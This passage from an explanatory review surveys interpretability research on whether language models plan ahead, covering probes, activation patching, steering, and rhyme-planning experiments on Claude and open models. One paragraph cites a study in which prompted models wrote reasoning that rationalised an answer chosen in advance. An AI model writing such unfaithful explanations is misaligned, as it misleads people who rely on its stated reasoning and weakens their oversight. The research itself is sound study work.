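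Written reasoning spread in this case, and training on outcomes may mostly reinforce that. A model that can write before it answers could solve the star graph by listing the path backwards from the goal, a task that GPT-2 Large learned almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning would reward this as much as tracing the path silently, and listing the path backwards is far easier to learn. Training on outcomes could therefore make a model much better at planning while improving its internal plans very little, or even reduce its need for them.

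*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) credits OpenAI's o1 models, which learned to reason this way, with a major advance in planning. Its analysis is theoretical and treats planning as finding a path through a graph. It finds a drawback in policy gradient, the family of methods most often used on language models. Unlike Q-learning, an alternative method, policy gradient doesn't preserve the variety of a model's answers once training accuracy reaches its maximum, which leaves the model with fewer routes to try.

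None of this directly tests whether reinforcement learning strengthens plans in the hidden states. Researchers could test that by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, without letting it write out its reasoning, to see whether representations of later content form earlier or have more influence on the words that lead up to it.

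## Can future text be read from hidden states, and does that show a plan?

To check whether a finished model looks ahead, researchers usually train a probe to predict its later text from its hidden states. This is a more direct check than examining how the model was trained, which doesn't settle the question.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has chosen an animal for a story before it starts writing. The researcher gives the model a thousand story prompts, saves the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and lets the model write. The researcher then labels each saved state with the animal that appeared in the story. The probe is trained on perhaps 60% of the labeled states. The researcher uses another 20% to choose settings, such as which layer to read, and the last 20% to test the probe. The language model's weights stay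 fixed throughout.

The simplest kind of probe is linear:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $p$ is the list of probabilities for the animals, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns. With four animals and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has 16,384 entries. If the four animals are equally common, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a test score of 60% would mean the hidden state contains some information about the upcoming animal.

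Researchers usually keep probes small, because a large one could work out the answer itself. A big enough probe could learn to add from hidden states that merely record problems like 17 + 25, and its success wouldn't show that the language model had added anything. *Pareto Probing* (2020) discusses the trade-off between keeping a probe simple and making it accurate enough to find what is there. It credits Hewitt and Liang with one check, selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version, such as one with arbitrary labels. If a probe scores 90% with the real labels and 85% with arbitrary ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to learn.

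### A few tokens ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state reveals more than the next token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Linear probes on a middle layer correctly predicted the token after next about 25% of the time, slightly better than the 20.1% achieved using counts of token pairs.

Pal and colleagues' better method used GPT-J itself to decode the hidden state. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into a second run on a neutral prompt, such as "Tell me something about", replacing the hidden state at the last word. If the model now writes "New York City", the information must have come from the copied state, because the new prompt doesn't mention the place. Replacing a hidden state with one from another run is called activation patching.

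Ordinary prompts drew out little of the information. When the researchers trained an artificial ten-token prompt to extract it, accuracy for the token after next rose to just over 48%. Accuracy for that token peaked in the middle layers, whereas information about the next token was clearest in the last layer. Names that span several tokens, like "New York City", were no easier to predict than other text.

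The test was fairly easy, though. Pal and colleagues included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". The researchers looked no more than four tokens ahead, which is too short a distance to show much about essays.

### Before the first word

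Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a whole response before the model had written any of it. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the base version of each, which has had pretraining but no further training as an assistant. All the models used greedy decoding. The probes had one small intermediate layer, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict one of six things:

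- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals appears in a story
- which of five options the model picks after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult exam question will be correct
- whether it will take the right side on a true or false statement after discussing it

For length and number of steps, Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They also tested each probe on a different dataset from the one it had learned from. These are the results for one model, Qwen2-7B:

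| Predicted property | Version | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Chat | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Response length | Base | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning steps | Chat | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.71 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.85 accounts for about 72% of the variation in length, and one of 0.57 for about 32%. On the other four tasks, the probes did better than random guessing for both chat and base models. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test with Llama-3 8B, one of the original chat models, they got an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. When the animals are equally common, F1 is close to the share of correct predictions, and random guessing would score about 0.25.

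A probe with an intermediate layer of only about eight units was enough to predict whether an answer would be right, and no task benefited from more than 128 units. Within a model family, larger models were easier to read than smaller ones. Dong and colleagues checked this for response length and animals, using models of up to 72 billion weights. A larger model from one family wasn't necessarily easier to read than a smaller one from another.

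Random guessing is a weak baseline for some of these tasks. Anyone can predict that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and harder maths problems generally take more steps. The probe may have detected the kind of question rather than anything the model had decided about its response. This seems especially likely for the exam questions. A probe that correctly predicts a wrong answer has probably detected a hard question, since the model presumably didn't plan to get it wrong. A predictor that reads only the text of the prompt would be a fairer baseline. The weaker results on different datasets also suggest that the probes relied partly on what the prompts in one dataset have in common, although Dong and colleagues reasonably point out that much of the accuracy remained.

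The choice of an animal or a multiple-choice option is more interesting, because the prompt doesn't obviously reveal it. Dong and colleagues also ran the probes for the animals, and for whether an exam answer would be right, at later points in the response. The probes' accuracy was high at the beginning, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as the model outlining its response, then concentrating on local wording, and finally returning to the larger plan.

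Both changes have simpler explanations. By the end of a story's lead-up, the text may contain clues such as whiskers or a bushy tail, which would help the probe whether or not the model had a plan. The drop in the middle could occur even if the model kept its plan, because later tokens can attend to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't need to copy the choice of animal to every new position.

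Dong and colleagues also asked the models, in separate runs, to estimate how long their answer would be or which animal they would choose. The base models did about as well as chance or worse, and the chat models did only slightly better. Both did far worse than the probes, so a model's own forecast is a poor guide to what its hidden states contain.

### Measuring shared information

A probe always contributes some ability of its own, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, therefore compared hidden states with each other, using mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

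$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often the values $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each occurs overall. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, equally often. If they always match, each determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. If they match half the time, it is zero.

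Hidden states contain too many numbers to count how often each combination occurs, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a neural network to compress a block of hidden states into one of a limited set of codes, from which a second network could roughly reconstruct the block. One code summarised the model's processing of the whole prompt, and another summarised the final-layer state from which the model picked a particular later token. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

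The compression throws away a lot of detail, so the absolute values mean little, and the researchers compared them only within the same experiment. For the study, they trained small models with the design of the smallest GPT-3, some on next-token prediction and others on multi-token prediction.

How far ahead the prompt's hidden states carried information about the output depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, the hidden states shared the most information with the choice of the first new token. By ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that amount.

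In a path-finding task much like Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, when the path had two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the choice of the second node than with the choice of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model was working backwards from the goal. Models trained to predict the next token did not learn that strategy on the star graphs, but on this task the next-token model found a correct path 92% of the time on the short version and 60% on a longer one. The multi-token model scored 88% and 85%.

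Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy that overlapped with neither. For example, both 1 → 11 → 8 → 2 and 1 → 17 → 13 → 2 might be correct. If the model wrote the first, the researchers checked whether the prompt's hidden states still held information about the second. On the short version, the next-token model's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy, and the multi-token model's shared 6.3 times as much. On the longer version, the ratios were only 1.5 and 1.8.

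The models had evidently done some work on paths they didn't take. This is consistent with comparing options before choosing, though the second path could also be a by-product of the search for the first. Either way, the hidden states contained a correct answer that the models didn't write. A probe might well find 17 and 13 in them, but treating those numbers as the model's plan would lead to a wrong prediction of what it wrote next.

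Mutual information also can't show that one state caused another. The prompt's hidden states and the later choices both depend on the same graph, so they could share information for that reason alone. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

### Information a model never uses

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate prediction without planning with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict from the hidden state at 6 that the model will write 16 five steps later, by adding ten. The model only adds two at each step, so it doesn't need to represent 16 until it is about to write it.

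Probes can also find information that is in the hidden states but plays no part in the output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with pre-transformer networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For the simplest network, it was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network had trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

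Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the ordinary mixed data but started them from random word representations, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. In a further experiment with artificial data, the networks encoded properties well above chance even though these properties were random noise with respect to the task, so training doesn't necessarily remove information that the task doesn't require.

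Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the same could be true of the animals in Dong and colleagues' stories. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Then they took two prompts that led to different animals and patched the hidden states at the last token of one prompt into the other, at every layer. If the choice of animal was stored in those states, the second story should have featured the first story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they patched, and in over 70% of cases the animal didn't change.

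This is fairly strong evidence that the states at that one position don't determine the animal, even though a probe can predict it from them. It is weaker evidence that no early choice exists, because later tokens could still attend to the rest of the prompt, including the original opening sentence, and a choice could be spread over several positions. Llama-3 8B also responded to the patch more often than the other models, so the information may have had some influence in the model Dong and colleagues studied.

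### Forward and backward planning

Because of such cases, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation causes, and an internal plan must meet two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an early representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or idea. Showing either one requires intervening on the hidden states.

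Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation of "Austin" does not cause "is", and there is no backward planning. In "is an accountant", by contrast, the word "an" depends on the word that follows it.

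*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions, but adds that planning succeeds only if the words leading up to the planned word make it more likely. For example, writing "an" makes "accountant" more likely because it rules out "bookkeeper". Similarly, much of the research on planning uses rhyming poems because the line has to lead up to a word whose position is known in advance.

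*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires both kinds of influence. If a feature represents a later word but affects the text only immediately before that word, the paper classes this as improvisation. It leaves the question open when the planned word already appears in the prompt, because the model might be attending to the prompt. This makes essays hard to study. A user who asks for an essay against school uniforms has supplied the thesis, so finding the thesis in the hidden states wouldn't show that the model had planned anything.

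Researchers have several ways to intervene. Patching carries over everything at a position, including whatever has nothing to do with the plan. Steering is more selective. The researcher works out a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to one concept, adds it to a hidden state, and checks how the output changes. Maar and colleagues, for example, wrote questions with the answer "heart" and others with the answer "eye". The direction from one answer to the other is the difference between the average hidden states at the question mark:

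$$s = m\,(\bar{h}_{\text{eye}} - \bar{h}_{\text{heart}})$$

The multiplier $m$ sets the strength, and they used 1.5. They add $s$ at a single token, the question mark of a new question about the heart, and let the model answer as usual. If the answer contains "eye", the steering has changed the planned word. If the article also changes from "a" to "an", the steering has affected the words leading up to the planned word too, which is the evidence needed for backward planning.

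Steering can also mislead, because a strong enough push can force a word into the text even if the model would never have used that direction by itself. Removing a representation, as Hanna and Ameisen did with "accountant", complements steering by testing whether the model's output depended on that representation.

Changing the prompt is a less precise intervention. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which prompts nudged models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote a chain of thought that rationalised this answer before giving it. Maar and colleagues see this as planning in both directions, with the answer settled early and the reasoning written to fit. This reading is plausible and would also explain how a probe could predict a multiple-choice answer before the model wrote its explanation. But the nudge stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could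 have influenced each step of the reasoning separately, without an early decision.

### Is the stricter definition too strict?

Dong and colleagues' definition is looser, but it still requires that the later property not be obvious from the very next token. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no in either French or English. A probe could predict "oui" or "non" rather than "yes" or "no" just by detecting that the first word will be French. To avoid such shortcuts, Dong and colleagues had the models explain their reasoning before choosing an option, and left out stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

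This requirement rules out the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, because all its later numbers can be predicted from the next one. It doesn't rule out properties that the probe could infer from the prompt, or information that the model carries but never uses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they leave testing for a causal effect to future research.

The stricter definition has a drawback too, because it excludes plans that don't affect the words leading up to the planned one. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so nothing before "fox" prepares for a fox in particular, and they take this as a sign that the model wasn't planning. But a novelist who had already decided to introduce a fox might write the same sentence. The failed patching experiment is better evidence against a plan here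 than the generic wording.

The looser definition is enough for some purposes. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to estimate how much computing power a response will need, or to flag an answer that is likely to be wrong. These forecasts only have to be accurate, whether or not the model uses the information. But its use does matter for drift, because a representation that the model never uses can't keep an essay on course.

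## Does Claude choose a rhyme before writing the line?

The best-known evidence that meets the stricter definition comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Under greedy decoding, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

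Claude could have found this rhyme in two ways. It could have improvised, writing the line word by word and waiting until the end to look for a word that rhymed and made sense. Or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it. Improvising is risky, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and most lines can't end sensibly with any of them. Even so, the Anthropic researchers expected improvisation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, they had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

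### Tracing "rabbit" backwards

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes in full. The transcoder imitates the parts of each layer that process information within one token position, and leaves attention as it is. It has 30 million features instead of neurons, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking for what those passages have in common.

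They then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to a given word. They started from the output, "rabbit", and traced back to the features that raised its score, then to the features that activated those, and so on back to the prompt. They discarded connections that contributed little and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

An important part of the graph ran through the line break, before the second line had begun. The line break is a token, so it has its own hidden states. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for words with that sound. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which raised the score of "rabbit" when the model reached the end of the second line, six words later. If Claude had improvised, sound and meaning should have come together at the end of that line instead.

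Lindsey and colleagues see the two candidates as a sign of planning, because the model seems to be comparing alternatives. That is weak evidence by itself, since any uncertain prediction of the line's last word would also include more than one candidate. Their experiments changing these features provide stronger evidence.

### Changing the ending

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers altered the original model's hidden states at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added "green", using a feature they had found in a different poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

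A further test makes it unlikely that the steering merely forced "green" into the text. Lindsey and colleagues again weakened "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened "green", this time at one token after another. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. If it had just made Claude more likely to write "green", it should have worked at least as well right before the end of the line.

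This is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers drew a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and activated features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording at this point changed to suit "habit". Hunger can be compared to a rabbit's, but not easily to a habit, so the line needed a different structure.

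This result is clearer than the one for animals in stories, where patching the end of the prompt rarely changed the animal. In the couplet, changing the states at a single position changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

### Twenty-five more poems

To test whether the result held beyond the one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The first line of one poem mentioned a silver moon, and its second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

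Other lines end with the injected word, but the rest of the line does little to set it up. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the second line became "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure counts only endings, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line changed to suit them. It may also be a little high. In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which appears among the examples of success even though it ends in "hare". If that isn't an oversight, the feature presumably represents the animal as much as the word.

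The researchers had also inserted these plans themselves. When they looked for plans that Claude had formed by itself, they found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. The study can't show whether, in the other half, Claude improvised or planned a word for which the substitute had no feature.

The method also fails more often than the published examples suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as a biased sample of successes, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

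### What the graphs could get wrong

A substitute can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy model whose true workings are known. The substitute, a transcoder, could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, and the usual penalty for having too many active features favoured this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that two types of transcoder can lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

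In the couplet, this casts most doubt on the details of how the sound of "it" leads to the candidate words and then to the last word. It casts less doubt on the effects of suppressing "rabbit", because the researchers observed those in Claude's own output. But suppression is a fairly drastic intervention, because it usually means setting features to a negative multiple of their normal value rather than to zero.

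The graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they can show that information from the line break reached the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the line break. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

### Translating a hidden state into English

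Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that describes a hidden state in ordinary language. Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state, so there were no correct examples to train the tool on directly. They therefore also trained a second model to turn the description back into the hidden state.

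Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$, which can be up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state from it. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one, $\hat{h}(z)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

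If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser less likely to write such descriptions. After training, the systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another version of Claude. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

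For the carrot couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. But the verbaliser that wrote the description is a full language model, so it might have inferred "rabbit" itself from a state that contained only a carrot and a rhyme, as an overly large probe might.

The researchers therefore edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt states, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering, which they added at the line break:

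$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the length of the push relative to the hidden state, so at 0.5 the push is half as long as the state. At 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

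The researchers report that the steering succeeded only about half the time. Even at the higher steering strengths, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some became incoherent. One contained the phrase "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is weaker evidence of backward planning than the original study provided. "Like a" fits "mouse" as well as "rabbit", so the line didn't need a new structure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the steering may have made "mouse" more likely in general, because the edited description contained that word. They steered only at the line break, so they can't rule this out by comparing the result with steering at other tokens, as Lindsey and colleagues could.

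They also tried replacing the hidden state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. Its plan may be in a different layer or spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt state may have been too inaccurate. But on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. This confirms the original finding more directly, because it changes the same model's rhyme at the same place with a different tool.

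The descriptions are unreliable in their details. The one for the carrot couplet gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, although the line ended in "grab it". It also mentioned a white jacket and painting in the summer. When the researchers checked descriptions of other texts, they found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. They suggest reading the descriptions for themes.

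Describing one token's hidden state also takes about 500 tokens of output, so the researchers consider it impractical to do this for every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A lens for words the model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less compute. It estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. This lens detected "halfway" and "done" while Claude was counting to five.

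The lens is based on small changes. Suppose someone nudges the hidden state at one position and layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. If the nudge is small enough, the effect is proportional to it, and a grid of numbers called the Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final state responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged this grid over many positions and a thousand passages of text:

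$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. Averaging removes most effects that depend on one particular context, and leaves what a state generally disposes the model to say. To read a hidden state $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own last step:

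$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the fixed matrix from that last step, and "norm" rescales the numbers first. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. On a set of rhyming poems, the Jacobian lens was substantially better than the logit lens at finding the planned word at the line break.

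Researchers can also use the lens to change a plan, because it assigns each token a direction in the hidden states. To swap two words, they measure how much of each direction a state contains and exchange the amounts. A state with 6 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 of "fight" and 6 of "light". The rest of the state stays the same.

In a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the swap, it wrote "Prepared to face the morning light", with "morning" replacing "coming" before the rhyme.

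In one way this is the neatest of the three experiments, because the swap replaces one workable plan with another. "Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", whereas "green" and "mouse" spoiled the rhyme. The earlier word also changed sensibly, since "morning" goes better with "light" than with "fight".

But the researchers made the swap at every token position, not just at the line break, so they were still adding "light" to the model's hidden state when it wrote "morning". The experiment therefore shows that a word still to come can shape the word before it. It doesn't show that the model stored its choice at the line break and retrieved it from there. The carrot couplet is better evidence for that.

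The paper describes only this one couplet in detail, so it is hard to tell how reliably such a swap would change other poems. On 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step, swaps gave the intended new answer 70% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In one example, the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In a related experiment, most failures occurred when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

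The lens also has limits. It produces little of use in the first third of the layers, and some of its rankings make no sense to readers. Because it works with single tokens, it shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot". The researchers built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including long ones, but it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the final answer too early. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. That hardly matters for a rhyme, which is a single word, but a list containing "uniforms", "schools" and "cost" wouldn't show what an essay was going to argue about them.

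### Closed models, studied by their maker

The three studies used different tools on different versions of Claude, and all found that an upcoming rhyme affected what the model wrote. But all three come from Anthropic and share an author, Jack Lindsey, so they are not independent. Because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, outsiders can't alter its hidden states to repeat the experiments.

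The plans were also short. In the carrot couplet, only six words separate the line break from "rabbit", although Anthropic wrote that Claude plans "many words ahead".

The methods are easier to check than the results on Claude. Anthropic's researchers released code for the natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens that works on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on the inner workings of language models, several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for such models.

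## Do other models plan ahead, and does size matter?

Outsiders can't alter Claude's hidden states, but they can alter those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Four studies have looked for plans in such models, and their findings differ mostly because the researchers intervened at different points in the text and counted different things as planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning (planning in the hidden states) a universal mechanism that exists even in models with 1 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large models "seldom plan far ahead". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models store an upcoming rhyme at the line break, as Claude does, and found that only one of fourteen both stored the rhyme there and used it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, a small Google model completed the carrot couplet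 by improvising.

### One word ahead

The clearest results concern very short plans, such as choosing "an" before writing "accountant" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They put one completed example before each description and recorded which article the model wrote next.

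When "a" was correct, all five models wrote it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is the safer guess because "a" is more common. The 4B and 8B models (with 4 and 8 billion weights) got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

The smaller models could do the subtraction, but the result didn't influence the verb that came before it. A companion test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models nearly always gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

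Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits with transcoders, much as Anthropic did for Claude, to see how "accountant" leads to "an". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. In cases where the model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article by default, without a plan.

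Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models. So these models have the connection from "accountant" to "an", but don't always use it. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing the model.

The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, merely because they resemble it. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the benefit disappeared, and the boost hurt as often as it helped. The plan therefore seems to work through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

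This ability varies by task. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the noun that follows, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features. The models did better in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". Swapping the planned noun's features changed the measure word as intended in up to 52% of cases, though the test had only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with those common in the training data.

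### Did steering change the plan or only the article?

Maar and colleagues report planning of this kind in all 23 models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model towards a different answer at the end of a question, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the relative probabilities of "an" and "a" shifted as expected. This seems to conflict with the failures of the smallest Qwen models.

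Hanna and Ameisen changed features that represented the planned noun, whereas Maar and colleagues added the average difference between the hidden states for two sets of questions. That difference may include information about the article itself, so steering could change "an" to "a" without making the model plan to say "heart".

Another of their experiments suggests that this can happen. They asked Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. When the correct answer was 1, steering the model towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number.

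Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb in about 9% of cases, and the number about as often. The effect was much stronger on the question about keys, with "is" in 93% of the answers and "1" in 58%. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so that question could account for most of the average effect. The keys question is still a good example of a plan, because the changed verb alone can't explain the changed number. When the researchers just wrote "is" into the text, the model never continued with "1".

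Similar short plans appear in computer code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, could solve. To count as planning, a feature had to represent a later token, and suppressing that feature early had to remove the later token and change both the next token and at least one in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 couldn't be classified.

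In one task, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with "digits.sort()". A feature for "sort" was already active before the model wrote "digits", and suppressing that feature led the model to write a different program, which looked for the largest single digit and failed the task. Writing "digits" was useful because "sort" would follow, just as "an" is right because "accountant" follows.

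Another example is much less convincing. The task was to "find the nth tetrahedral number", and the researchers trace the model's plan for the formula back to the word "find". But "tetrahedral" comes after "find", and a hidden state can't draw on later tokens, so the feature at "find" can't be a plan for that formula. Suppressing a feature can evidently change a later token and the words leading up to it even when the feature doesn't hold a plan.

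### Do the words lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues used rhymes to test longer plans. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", with 105 first lines for each group. They used 85 lines to work out the steering directions and kept 20 for testing. They steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and had the model write 50 second lines for each test line.

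When steered towards a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The main exceptions were two small models that rhymed badly even without steering. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

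In this example, the words before the rhyme changed to suit it. To measure how often this happens, the researchers removed the first line and had the model write the last word of the second line again. For instance, one second line, written to rhyme with "brick", was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model then receives only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no mention of a rhyme, and has to supply the next word. If it still picks a word ending in "-ick" unusually often, the earlier words in the line must make that ending more likely.

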